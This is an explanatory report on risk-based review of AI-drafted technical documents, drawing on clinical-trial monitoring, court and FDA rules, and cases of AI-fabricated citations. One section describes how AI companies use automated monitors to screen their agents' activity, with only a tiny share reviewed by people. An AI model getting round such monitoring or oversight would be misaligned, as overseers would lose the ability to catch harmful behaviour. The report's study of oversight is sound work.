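# How much human checking AI-drafted technical documents need: evidence from risk-based monitoring of clinical trials

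## The question and the vocabulary of trial monitoring

A clinical study report is a drug company's account of one clinical trial, from its design to its statistical results, for the regulators who decide on the medicine. A report can run to 300 pages and used to take months to write, according to *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude*, a customer story from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. At some large drug companies, a language model now writes the first draft. Merck (2025) reported that its system can do this in as little as five minutes and that the company had already submitted reports produced this way.

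Merck reports that a first draft fully reviewed by people now takes 80 hours, down from 180. Only five minutes of that is AI drafting, so almost all of the remaining time is human work. Merck also reported half as many errors as before, in categories from data to typography, but it gave no count, so we don't know how many remain. A well-liked draft can also be unsafe. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review by Huang, Zhu and Ni, covers AI-written medical reports, mostly on imaging. It describes a chest X-ray study in which the AI reports were equivalent or preferred in 77.7% of cases in one dataset and 56.1% in another, but clinically significant errors persisted.

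Suppose a drafted report contains 400 claims, where a claim is one statement that somebody can check separately, against a source or by calculation, such as "eleven participants in the treatment group had a serious adverse event". Forty of the claims are critical because they give doses, results on the trial's endpoints (the outcomes it exists to measure) or serious adverse events, such as deaths and hospital admissions. The other 360 cover visit schedules, numbers of sites, equipment, background and so on. A handful of the 400 are wrong, and nobody knows how many or which. These numbers are illustrative, but the situation is common. The question is what the reviewer should read when they don't have time to check all 400 properly.

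Reviewers check a claim by tracing it to its source. The testing firm Resaro examined a drafting tool at the same company, which trades as MSD outside the United States and Canada. Its human reviewers asked whether each stated fact led directly back to the trial's protocol (its written plan) or to the tables, listings and figures from the statistical analysis. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes the test, in which a hallucination meant any content that adds unsupported or fabricated details, or that misrepresents or omits critical information from those sources. Tracing the claims in a draft can miss omissions. If the draft leaves out a death, that death is not one of the 400 claims, so a reviewer could confirm every claim and still pass a bad report.

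Drug companies had already faced a similar choice over the data inside such reports. They used to pay people to check nearly every figure against the patient's file. Many later cut back, and researchers ran randomised comparisons of heavier and lighter checking. This report looks at clinical trials because of those comparisons, and understanding them requires some specialised terms.

### From the medical record to the database

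A trial's data begin as source records, such as hospital charts, laboratory results, patient questionnaires and readings from wearable devices. Staff at the investigator site, usually a hospital or clinic, enter the data the protocol requires in a case report form, which has the same fields for every participant and is now mostly electronic. The entries go to the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, and are combined in one database. Automatic checks and data managers raise queries about odd values, and the sites answer them. Statisticians then analyse the data and produce the tables on which the study report is based.

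Errors can enter at any step along this route. *Source Data Verification (SDV) Quality in Clinical Research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest error rate at the step where a person reads a medical record and copies out what the trial needs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the current edition of an international standard for running trials, says that the reported data should agree with the source records or the discrepancy should be explained.

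Ensuring this is part of monitoring, for which the sponsor is responsible. Monitors work for the sponsor or a contractor it hires, and they may not take part in the clinical conduct of the trial at the site they monitor. Besides checking data, they confirm that participants consented before joining and met the entry criteria, and they check how the site stores the drug and whether it reports adverse events on time.

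Source data verification (SDV) is the part of the job closest to proofreading. The monitor compares the case report form with the medical chart. If the chart has a systolic blood pressure of 142 and the form has 124, the site corrects the form. In source data review, the monitor reads the same chart to judge whether the site keeps proper records and followed the protocol. The monitor may find that a participant was taking a drug that should have kept them out of the trial, even though every field on the form matches the chart. The two activities overlap in practice because a monitor looking for omissions has to read much of the chart anyway, and Hamidi and colleagues often could not tell which activity had produced a published finding.

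Monitors traditionally did both during visits to the site, known as on-site monitoring, though they can now do some of this work remotely with read-only access to the records. In central monitoring, which needs no visit, someone at the sponsor, often a statistician, looks across the accumulated data for patterns that no single record would show, such as a site whose blood pressures hardly vary or one with far fewer adverse events than the others. This can expose a badly calibrated device or invented patients, but usually not a single transcription error, such as 142 entered as 124.

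### Why sponsors checked everything, and why many stopped

Traditionally, monitors visited trial sites often and performed 100% source data verification (SDV), comparing every field with its source. International guidelines did not require this. It appealed to sponsors partly because it gave them a short answer to any question about quality. Hamidi and colleagues give that answer as "all data were verified against the source", and object to the inference that the data were therefore correct. Fraud also contributed. After it was discovered in a US research group on breast and bowel cancer, the National Institutes of Health tightened the monitoring requirements for the trials it funded.

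Duke-Margolis' *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019) records other, more mundane reasons from a workshop of regulators, sponsors and contractors. Some people in the industry believed that reviewing everything was the best way to minimise risk. Sponsors and contractors had also come to use SDV to quantify work, evaluate sites and price bids.

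SDV was expensive for a check on copying, even by the low estimate, though nobody seems to know its cost well. Hamidi and colleagues cite estimates that it takes 46% of on-site monitoring time and between 25% and 40% of the cost of a trial. The publications behind those estimates date from 1999 to 2016, and one is a survey of Swedish drug companies. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues take a figure of up to 25% from the same survey but apply it to a broader item, on-site monitoring with SDV as its main purpose.

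The US Food and Drug Administration's *Oversight of Clinical Investigations* (2013) officially encouraged less checking by backing risk-based monitoring, which concentrates oversight on the data, procedures and sites where errors would matter most or are most likely. The European Medicines Agency also backed this approach that year. Under the present international guideline, monitors may compare a sample of the reported data with source records, and may need to adjust the sample if earlier results were poor. They should still verify the data identified as more critical in the monitoring plan.

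A survey presented at the Duke-Margolis workshop found that by 2019 only 1 of 18 companies in TransCelerate, an industry group that promotes risk-based monitoring, still required 100% SDV. But Hamidi and colleagues put industry adoption of reduced SDV at just 20% before the COVID-19 pandemic. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless practice lagged well behind large companies' policies. One workshop participant also said that smaller sponsors still commonly checked everything.

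### The same terms on the 400 claims

A consequential error is one that could change a decision, harm someone or invalidate the document's conclusion. For example, reporting eight serious adverse events when the table lists eleven is consequential, but misspelling an investigator's name is not. Trial auditors make a similar distinction when they grade findings. In the audits that Sheetz and colleagues collected, a critical finding was a deficiency that damaged participants' safety or the integrity of the data, or that involved fraud or a breach of law. Major findings were mostly deficiencies that could cause such damage. Other studies use different definitions, so their counts are hard to compare.

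In exhaustive review, a person checks all 400 claims. In targeted checking, they check the claims that seem most important or most likely to be wrong, often with a random sample of the rest. Here, that means the 40 critical claims and perhaps 60 of the 360 routine ones. The sample will miss most of the errors in the routine claims, but finding several gives the reviewer reason to keep checking.

How well either approach works depends on reviewer sensitivity and targeting accuracy. Reviewer sensitivity is the chance that a reviewer notices an error in a passage they check. A reviewer who reads ten wrong claims and notices six has an estimated sensitivity of 60%. Targeting accuracy is the share of consequential errors that lie in the part chosen for checking. Suppose the draft contains five consequential errors, four among the 40 critical claims and one elsewhere, in a sentence about how the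 statisticians treated participants who dropped out. Choosing the 40 critical claims then gives a targeting accuracy of 80%.

The only advantage of exhaustive review is its targeting accuracy, which is guaranteed to be 100% because it checks every claim. It does not improve sensitivity, and may well reduce it if the reviewer must spread a fixed number of hours over ten times as many claims.

### Yield and sensitivity

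Sensitivity is hard to observe, but an organisation can easily count yield, the number or share of items that checking corrects. Much of the argument about SDV is based on yields.

The best-known figures come from Sheetz and colleagues, who in 2014 analysed 1,168 completed studies from 53 sponsors. In the median study, SDV led to the correction of 1.1% of the data on the electronic case report forms, and corrections by any method came to 3.7%. They concluded that SDV has a negligible effect on data quality. The Duke-Margolis summary cites the 1.1% as evidence that transcription errors are infrequent, calling it the share of data that "required correction". However, the figure counts only data that were corrected, so it doesn't show how much needed correction.

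The running example shows the gap. A reviewer reads all 400 claims and corrects four, a yield of 1%. If the draft had four wrong claims, the reviewer found every one. If it had twelve, the reviewer found a third of them and eight are still there. The list of corrections looks the same either way. Leaving aside corrections that are themselves mistaken,

yield = error rate × sensitivity

and a yield of 1% fits an error rate of 1% with perfect checking just as well as an error rate of 3% with a sensitivity of one third.

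In the same analysis, 32% of all corrections in the median study came through SDV. This is a share of corrections rather than SDV's sensitivity, because it leaves out errors that every method missed. The sensitivity could be lower than 32% if every method missed many errors, or higher because automatic checks may have removed some errors before a monitor looked. The attribution to SDV is also approximate, because Sheetz and colleagues credited it with corrections that sites made within a set period after a monitor's check and that no other kind of query explained. They worked for drug companies and for Medidata, a supplier of trial software, and wrote on behalf of TransCelerate.

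A sponsor can still use yield to judge what it gets for its money, and can fairly complain about few corrections per hour, whatever the reason for them. But yield does not measure how many errors remain.

Answering that requires a gold standard, meaning independent knowledge of which items are wrong. Hamidi and colleagues searched for studies that had measured SDV this way. They found 28 relevant articles, 16 of them quantitative, and none had measured SDV's sensitivity against the truth. One study treated 100% SDV as the gold standard but acknowledged that errors remain in fully verified data. A mismatch between form and chart also doesn't prove that the form is wrong, because the error may be in the chart.

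Resaro's test of the drafting tool has the same gap. A language model compared the draft with its sources and flagged suspect passages, which people then reviewed. This review can reveal false alarms but not how many errors the model missed. Resaro also had no access to the original sources and reconstructed them from the finished report, so an error in that report could carry over into the sources used for checking.

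### What the comparison assumes

In this comparison, the document corresponds to the trial, the claim to the data point, and the reviewer to the monitor. The protocol and the statistical tables correspond to the medical record. Checking all 400 claims corresponds to 100% SDV, and checking the critical 40 plus a sample of the others corresponds to targeted SDV. If trials with less SDV have no more major or critical findings, that favours targeted checking of documents. This inference assumes that reviewers miss errors about as often as monitors do, and that the critical 40 contain the consequential errors about as reliably as a monitoring plan identifies the data that matter.

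The comparison between trials and documents is weak in one respect. Of the 1,376 major or critical audit findings that eight companies reported to Sheetz and colleagues, only 157, about 11%, concerned source data verification (SDV). Most of the others concerned source data review or the investigator's oversight of the site, which monitors can keep watching after they cut back on SDV. In a document, nearly every problem is a faulty claim or a missing one, so a reviewer who skips claims has fewer other ways to catch problems.

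## The case for a person checking every statement

The argument for having a person check every claim before a document goes out is that one wrong claim can do serious harm, and AI errors can turn up anywhere in it. Whoever signs the document also answers for all of it.

If one of the 400 claims gives a dose ten times too high, the accuracy of the other 399 doesn't protect the patient. Lowering the error rate may not reduce the number of errors either, because AI also makes it easier to produce more documents. A company that halves its error rate but drafts three times as many reports ends up with 50% more errors than before. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions whose reviewers can't keep up with AI-written submissions, Naito (2026) argues that where mistakes do severe damage, what people can tolerate depends on the absolute number of consequential failures.

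The worry that errors can be anywhere in an AI draft comes from how language models write. When human authors don't know something, they often leave a gap or write a vague sentence, but a model can invent a reference in prose as confident as the rest, so the reader gets no warning.

Hardly anyone disputes the premise about accountability. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns life sciences companies in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that they remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its omissions. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina likewise held that an attorney is responsible for the authorities in a brief, however they got there.

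### What courts and the FDA require

Courts have defined the duty to check most precisely, but only for citations. The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI)* says lawyers who draft written submissions with generative AI must verify that every citation exists, is accurate and is relevant to the case. The Local Court of New South Wales' *Practice Note* adopted the state Supreme Court's version of this rule from 12 January 2026. Lawyers can't use another AI program to do the checking, according to the law firm Barry Nilsson's summary, *NSW Supreme Court’s new rules for AI in legal practice*.

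California's Court of Appeal took a similar position in *Noland v. Land of the Free* in September 2025. In a passage quoted by TDCAA (2025), an association of Texas prosecutors, the court called it a "fundamental duty of attorneys" to read the legal authorities they cite.

These rules require someone to check every citation in a brief, but not each of its many statements about what happened between the parties, though lawyers are responsible for those too. In effect, the courts chose a kind of claim that AI often gets wrong and that a reader can easily check, and required every claim of that kind to be verified. This is closer to checking the 40 critical claims than to checking all 400.

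The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has made a broader demand. In October 2025 it inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. The firm said it had used AI agents to create its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how a factory makes and tests each drug. In its warning letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA cited the firm for failing to review these documents for accuracy and compliance.

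Purolea had already stopped making drugs. The agency wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised person from its quality unit, which approves or rejects procedures and batches, must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent".

"Any output" is very broad, but the agency didn't say whether the reviewer must check each claim. It also didn't quote any incorrect sentence from the AI-written documents. The failure it described in most detail was an omission. Purolea had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a manufacturing process reliably yields the intended product. When investigators pointed this out, the firm replied that its AI agent had never told it about the requirement. A reviewer would have needed to know the law to notice the omission.

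Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells this kind of expert advice, uses the case to argue for review by specialists, partly because omissions are harder to find than inventions. That seems right, but it supports using competent reviewers more than it supports checking every statement. Exponent's article also says the FDA stated that firms must validate any AI system they use. The letter contains no such statement, and checking each claim against it would have caught the mistake.

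### Three failures and who had read the text

The lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT and other tools to "enhance" his briefs and filed them without checking that the citations were real. The court counted 21 fabrications among the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, according to the Akron Legal News, and concluded that he had not read the cases. Opposing counsel appeared unaware of the problem until the court raised it, according to McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State’s First Published Opinion*. The case for exhaustive review is easiest to make here, because anyone who had looked up the 23 quotations would have stopped the brief from being filed.

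The best-known failure outside the courts was a report that the consultancy Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. It reviewed the Targeted Compliance Framework, the system for penalising welfare recipients who miss obligations such as looking for work. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited books and articles that don't exist and attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

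Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Australian Department of Finance later released as *FOI 25-26/084* (2025), that its team had used AI for two "publishing related tasks" shortly before issuing the report. The tasks were to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. For the citations, the team gave the tool its full source list.

This case is the best evidence for the premise that errors can appear anywhere. Few people planning a risk-based check would have put footnote formatting near the top of their list. But anyone who knew that AI had just rewritten the footnotes would have known to check them, so a record of where the AI had worked would have made targeted checking much better.

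It is unclear how much review the text received. Deloitte's letter of 2 September said that staff had reviewed the AI output and corrected some errors but not all. Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both statements can be true if staff reviewed the output without following the firm's procedures.

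An official at the client had also clicked through at least some of the footnotes before publication. The Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025) include an email of 1 July listing twelve formatting problems, nine of them about broken links in footnotes. None of the twelve concerned whether a cited work existed, and the invented books had no links, so testing links would not have exposed them.

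Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, caught the errors and said he had alerted the media (Fortune, 2025). When a newspaper asked about the references on 22 August, Deloitte drafted a statement conceding only that "a few titles did not fully match the corresponding sources". The department's files contain a later check of the report's notes, in which the checker marked about a third of about 140 entries for review. Some of the problems were trivial, such as a misspelt name, but other entries cited works that the checker couldn't find. The checker also treated one repeated mistake inconsistently, flagging the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in three notes and passing it as accurate in two.

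Deloitte then carried out a full review under its chief risk officer and maintained that the corrections didn't affect its findings. But in a letter included in a second release, also titled *Documents released under FOI* (2025), the department wrote that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of the analysis, and asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587. One wrong reference did bear on the argument. According to the academic, Deloitte had cited an article in support of its proposed design for the system when the article argued the opposite. The department published the corrected report in October and replaced it on 3 February 2026 with a version containing further corrections. Its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) doesn't describe those further corrections.

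The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell already required its lawyers, in its manual, to check independently "all answers, case citations, and other information or work product" that they get from an AI program, and trained them to "trust nothing and verify everything". On 9 April 2026 the firm still filed an emergency motion containing AI errors in a New York bankruptcy court. Another firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, alerted Sullivan & Cromwell to the errors.

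Sullivan & Cromwell told the judge in its letter of apology, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited* (2026), that its lawyers had not followed the firm's AI policy. Its general procedure for reviewing citations had also missed the errors. The firm corrected 21 paragraphs of the motion. In one it changed the volume, page and year of a cited decision, and in another it replaced a quotation with quite different words from the same opinion. When the firm reread its other filings in the case, it found more mistakes, including errors in the titles of reports by the UN and Amnesty International, but it did not believe that AI had caused these.

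People at Sullivan & Cromwell did carry out the citation review, and they missed the errors. Nobody there carried out an exhaustive review, so a defender of that method can fairly say that the case proves little against it. But the case does show that a firm with a strict rule, mandatory training and a great deal to lose can still file a document that nobody has properly checked.

Such cases have continued. In July, *PwC published 'thought leadership' reports marred by AI hallucinations* (The Irish Times, 2026) described PwC, another large consultancy, as the latest to be caught. In November, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported allegations that a single paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies. These are the failures that somebody noticed and publicised, so they can't show how often AI-drafted documents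 go wrong.

### Does answering for everything mean reading everything?

Professionals often sign for work they have only partly checked. A financial auditor gives an opinion on a company's accounts after testing a sample of its transactions. An engineer accepts the concrete in a bridge after crushing a few cylinders cast from the same pours. Sponsors of clinical trials are responsible for data that their monitors only partly verify, a practice the FDA has encouraged. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, a US lawyer's signature on a filing certifies only "a reasonable inquiry". But courts have decided that a reasonable inquiry into a citation includes reading the source.

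So accountability alone doesn't require anyone to read everything. The argument also depends on the premise that only a full check gives the signer good enough grounds to sign.

Defenders of full checking reply that auditors and engineers know their error rates. An auditor decides beforehand how large a misstatement would matter to someone relying on the accounts, and chooses the sample accordingly. An engineer has decades of test results, and concrete from one pour is much the same throughout, so a test cylinder is good evidence about the rest. But an error in claim 12 of an AI draft may reveal little about claim 212, and the supplier may have replaced the model before the next report. An organisation that has never measured its drafting tool's error rate has no basis for choosing a sample as an auditor does.

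This reply is a good reason to measure the error rate, which can be done by random sampling. Suppose a reviewer checks 60 of the 360 routine claims, chosen at random, and finds no errors. If 16 of the 360 were wrong, a sample of 60 would miss all of them only about one time in twenty. The reviewer can therefore be fairly confident that the 360 claims contain no more than about 16 errors, assuming they would notice any error in the claims they read.

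Whether that is good enough depends on what harm the errors could do. Sixteen mistakes about visit schedules and equipment might be tolerable, but one wrong dose is not. Sampling can put an upper limit on the number of errors, but it can't show that there are none. The case for checking every statement is therefore strong where almost any claim could do harm, and much weaker where most couldn't. Defenders of full checking would point out that one of the five consequential errors in the running example was among the routine claims.

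### What the view assumes about reviewers

Checking every statement works only if reviewers notice the errors. If a signature is supposed to mean that no consequential errors remain, reviewers have to catch close to 100% of them. A reviewer who reads all 400 claims but has a 60% chance of noticing each consequential error would miss two of the five on average.

A more modest defence is that reading everything catches more than the alternative. Checking the 40 critical claims covers four of the five consequential errors. Leaving aside any sample of the routine claims, exhaustive review catches more on average if

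sensitivity when reading all 400 > 0.8 × sensitivity when reading the 40

A reviewer who notices 90% of the errors when concentrating on 40 claims would have to notice more than 72% when reading 400.

Whether reviewers can properly check every statement depends partly on time. If a proper check takes six minutes per claim, 400 claims take 40 hours. A reviewer with 20 hours must either skip half the claims or spend only three minutes on each. Naito writes the general condition for having enough time as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' available time. Naito argues that when the work exceeds the available time, reviewers are less likely to detect an error, whether they skip items or hurry through them.

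Naito is mainly concerned with patent offices, courts and journals, which can't control how much people send them. A drug company decides how many reports to draft, so defenders of checking every statement can answer that it should hire more reviewers or write fewer reports. That would fix the shortage of reviewers' time, but it would not help with errors that reviewers miss even when they have enough time.

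## Three alternatives: checking by risk, screening by software, preventing errors

An organisation that doesn't want to rely on people reading everything has three options. Reviewers can check only the most important claims, software can screen everything and flag suspect passages for people to check, or the organisation can change how it drafts so that fewer errors arise. It could combine these approaches, but their advocates make different assumptions about where errors occur and who or what can find them.

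### Checking by risk

In 2013, companies running major drug trials typically sent monitors to each site every four to eight weeks. In guidance that year, the FDA acknowledged that companies did this partly because they thought the agency preferred frequent visits and 100% verification. It said its regulations don't prescribe a monitoring method. Regulators had also relied on large trials with no regular site visits, such as the ISIS trials of heart attack treatments.

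The FDA's main argument was that some errors matter more than others. Random errors in a few participants' ages will hardly change a trial's result, but a few errors in the endpoints can change it a great deal, as can failing to report a rare but important adverse event. The FDA added that, in its experience, infrequent errors in non-critical data were unlikely to alter its conclusions about whether a product was safe and effective.

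The condition that errors fall at random is important because errors that all favor the drug don't cancel out as random ones tend to. An AI draft could easily contain errors that all lean the same way, since one misreading of a table can affect every sentence based on it.

The FDA admitted that it had little evidence that any monitoring method, including site visits, worked better than another. It cited a review of one international trial, which concluded that central monitoring could have identified more than 90% of what monitors had found on site. The review made this judgement in hindsight, and randomised comparisons came later.

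ICH E6(R3), the current international guideline, applies the same reasoning to trial design. According to Galio (2026), in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked*, most of it took effect in the EU in July 2025, and the FDA released its final version that September. In the text published by the European Medicines Agency, quality means fitness for purpose, so the data must be good enough for the decisions that depend on them but don't have to be perfect.

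Sponsors begin by identifying the trial's critical-to-quality factors, the features that protect participants and make the results reliable and interpretable. These normally include whether participants gave informed consent, whether they met the entry criteria and whether staff measured the endpoints as the protocol required. For each risk to these factors, the sponsor considers how likely it is, how much damage it would do and how easily someone would detect it. Detectability is easy to overlook. A wrong dose in a well-written sentence may get past every reader, whereas the first person to open a report will notice a missing page.

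Where relevant, the sponsor also sets acceptable ranges in advance, which makes it harder to argue afterwards that a result outside them is fine. For example, it might decide that no more than 5% of participants may lack a final measurement of the main endpoint. If 8% do, the sponsor has to find out whether something is wrong with the trial as a whole, and it should disclose the breach in the clinical study report.

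The last part is escalation, which means passing a problem to someone with the authority to act on it. FDA's *A Risk-Based Approach to Monitoring of Clinical Investigations Questions and Answers* (2023) recommends that monitoring plans describe which kinds of problem staff must escalate immediately and how the sponsor will work out whether a problem at one site exists at others. The FDA also asks sponsors to watch for unlikely risks that could do serious damage.

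### A risk-based plan for one document

None of this guidance was written for checking AI drafts, but its steps carry over fairly easily to the report with 400 claims.

1. Before the model drafts anything, list the claims that decisions will rest on. The reviewer should make the list from the protocol and the statistical tables, because a list made from the draft can't reveal that the draft leaves out a death.
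2. Grade each claim by how much harm an error would do and how likely an error is. Likelihood depends partly on what the model had to do. Copying a number is easier than combining three tables into a sentence, and citations have a bad record.
3. Check every claim in the top grade against its source.
4. Check a random sample of the rest, having decided beforehand how many errors are acceptable.
5. If the sample contains more errors than that, widen the check. The reviewer should also look for a common cause. If a wrong visit schedule came from an outdated version of the protocol, every claim drawn from that version needs checking. An invented number in the top grade should go straight to the person who will sign the report.

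Grading the claims can identify critical ones that an obvious selection would miss. In the running example, one consequential error was outside the 40 critical claims, in the sentence about participants who dropped out. A statistician grading the claims would probably have put that sentence in the top grade, because the way a trial handles dropouts can change its result. That would have raised targeting accuracy from 80% to 100% with one more check. The FDA likewise advises sponsors to involve people from several disciplines in designing quality into a trial.

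The rule for widening the check involves a trade-off. Suppose the reviewer samples 60 of the 360 routine claims and notices every error in the sample. The chance of triggering a wider check is then:

| Wrong claims among the 360 | Widen after one error | Widen after two errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 3% |
| 18 | 97% | 83% |

Checking the remaining 300 claims would take 30 hours at six minutes each. Under the stricter rule, a draft with only two routine errors would require this wider check almost a third of the time. Under the looser rule, a draft with 18 errors would go without the wider check about one time in six. The better rule depends on how much harm a routine error could do, and the official guidance gives no number for this.

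If exactly one of the 360 is wrong, a sample of 60 has a one in six chance of including it, so the plan depends heavily on the grading.

A trial can last for years, so the sponsor has time to adjust its monitoring as problems appear. A reviewer may finish a report in a week, so the organisation has to do most of its learning between documents, by recording which kinds of claim were wrong in earlier drafts. The FDA also suggests monitoring some trials intensively at the start and less once procedures have settled down. For documents, this could mean checking every claim in the first ten reports from a new drafting tool and using the results to plan lighter checks. The organisation would need to repeat this process when the supplier changes the model.

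### Screening by software

Grading claims by risk requires someone to predict where the important errors will be, whereas software can read everything without such a prediction. The FDA noted that central analysis of clinical trials can reveal signs of fabrication even in non-critical data that monitors would not otherwise have examined closely.

A program could compare all 400 claims in a report with the protocol and tables and flag 30 that seem wrong. At six minutes per claim, a person could check those in three hours, instead of spending 40 hours on the whole document. This works only if the program flags most of the errors that matter, and there is separate evidence on how often software does that.

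AI companies already use much the same approach to supervise their own AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks such as writing and running code. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures from the companies' own reports. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, or one to two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarises the flagged records, and people then review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding agents' records went forward for review.

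Nobody could read tens of millions of records a week, so these companies have little choice if they want to run so many agents. But the figures show only how little people read and don't measure how much the monitors miss. The monitors are also mostly used to detect harmful behaviour, which is a different task from finding a false statement in a report. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, see the practice as a warning. They argue that the volume of AI work pushes reviewers either to rubber-stamp it or to hand more of the review to AI.

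Anthropic and OpenAI sell the kind of model that a screening program would use, and vendors of checking tools gain when a client replaces hours of human review with a subscription. Because of these commercial interests, a buyer should ask who tested the tool and what share of known errors it flagged in similar documents.

Software can also help reviewers compare many outputs at once, which can reveal patterns they would miss by checking each one separately. In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer that used an AI tool to grade the seriousness of deviations (departures from its manufacturing procedures). Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked reasonable. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of grades by site, they found that the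 tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk.

The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging. The tool searched for words such as "sterile", and when it didn't find them it graded deviations as low or medium risk, including some that should have been high. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but a similar problem would be easy to miss in documents too. If a drafting tool tended to describe adverse events as milder than the tables show, a reviewer might accept each sentence as a matter of wording, but the pattern would be obvious from a comparison of fifty reports.

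Naito objects that any checker that can make mistakes needs checking too. If someone signs a report because software found nothing wrong, and nobody has verified the software, they are certifying text that no one has reviewed. This objection is fair when the software is untested. An organisation can partly answer it by planting known errors in a draft to see how many the program flags, and by having people check a random sample of the claims it passed. If it flagged 30 of 400 claims, they would sample from the other 370. But these checks bring back some of the human work that the software was supposed to save.

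### Preventing errors

Advocates of prevention think that organisations that concentrate on checking start too late. The FDA wrote in its 2013 guidance that monitoring alone cannot ensure quality, and that a badly designed or ambiguous protocol can make a trial unreliable however rigorous the monitoring is. If a protocol doesn't say whether patients should sit or stand for blood pressure readings, the data may be useless even if a monitor checks every figure against its source and finds nothing to correct. The agency therefore suggested that sponsors change the protocol to remove the sources of some risks.

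One way to prevent errors in AI drafting is to stop the model from writing numbers. The model can write a sentence with a blank for the number of serious adverse events, and ordinary software can fill the blank from the statistical table, so the model can't miscopy the number. Someone still has to check that the blank points to the right cell and that the sentence doesn't attribute the treatment group's events to the placebo group. If the company uses the same template for every report, it can check the link between the blank and the cell once and reuse it.

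The company can also restrict what the model writes. It can take background on the disease from text that specialists have already approved, and use reference-management software to format citations from stored records so that the model doesn't generate them. Citing from stored records would have prevented some of Deloitte's trouble in Australia. Cutting unnecessary claims, for example from 400 to 250, also leaves a reviewer less to check. Similarly, under ICH E6(R3), sponsors should avoid collecting unnecessary data.

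Requiring the model to give a source for each claim prevents fewer errors than one might expect, because the model can cite a real source that doesn't support the claim. The main benefit is that the reviewer doesn't have to search for the source. If a link to the exact row of a table cuts the time per claim from six minutes to three, a reviewer can properly check all 400 claims in 20 hours instead of 40. A measure meant to prevent errors can therefore also make full checking more practical.

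The organisation can also limit how much it produces. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* applies this idea to patent offices and similar institutions. These institutions need to control the flow of AI-written applications, but deciding which ones deserve attention means judging their content. AI may make mistakes in judging it, and human review uses up the time the institution was trying to save. Naito proposes counting things instead of judging content, and calls this "content-judgment bypass".

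For a patent application, the things to count include the number of claims, the length of the specification and the number of references. Dividing each count by the median for past applications gives a ratio x, and the score multiplies these ratios together:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

The weights w account for some features taking longer to review than others. With every weight set to 1, an application at twice the median on three features scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. One with ten times the median number of claims, but a fifth of the median length and references, scores 10. Without the minimum of 1, it would score 0.4, and applicants could offset a very large number of claims by keeping the text short.

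Applications above a threshold face a delay that the submitter can't pay to avoid, and the institution caps its reviewers' hours. Naito argues that hiring alone can't solve the problem if submissions keep growing. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. In Naito's simulations, limiting the flow gained a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. The simulations use assumed growth rates, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if the effect on workload faded within about six years.

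A drug company controls its own output, so it doesn't need to make anyone wait, but the cap on hours is still useful. If reviewers have 100 hours a week and a proper check takes 40, they can finish two reports and start a third, and the other reports should wait. Naito proposes using work records to plot workload against missed errors, then setting the limit below the point where misses start to rise. Planted errors can show whether reviewers are getting worse.

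Such a limit reduces the benefit of AI drafting. If each of Merck's drafts still takes 80 hours of human work, faster drafting won't let the company finish many more reports.

### Europe's draft rule on generative models

An organisation could also choose not to use language models for its most important documents. European regulators proposed something close to this for drug factories in July 2025, in a draft annex to the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The European Commission consulted on the draft jointly with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspection authorities.

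Under PIC/S's draft *Annex 22*, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The same applies to all other models that might give different outputs for identical inputs. Manufacturers may use generative AI and large language models in non-critical work, but qualified staff should always be responsible for making sure that the outputs suit their purpose.

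For the more predictable models that it does allow, the draft also lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company should then keep records of the reviews and monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process. Someone may have to review every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model. For non-critical uses of generative AI, companies may consider the same principles where they apply.

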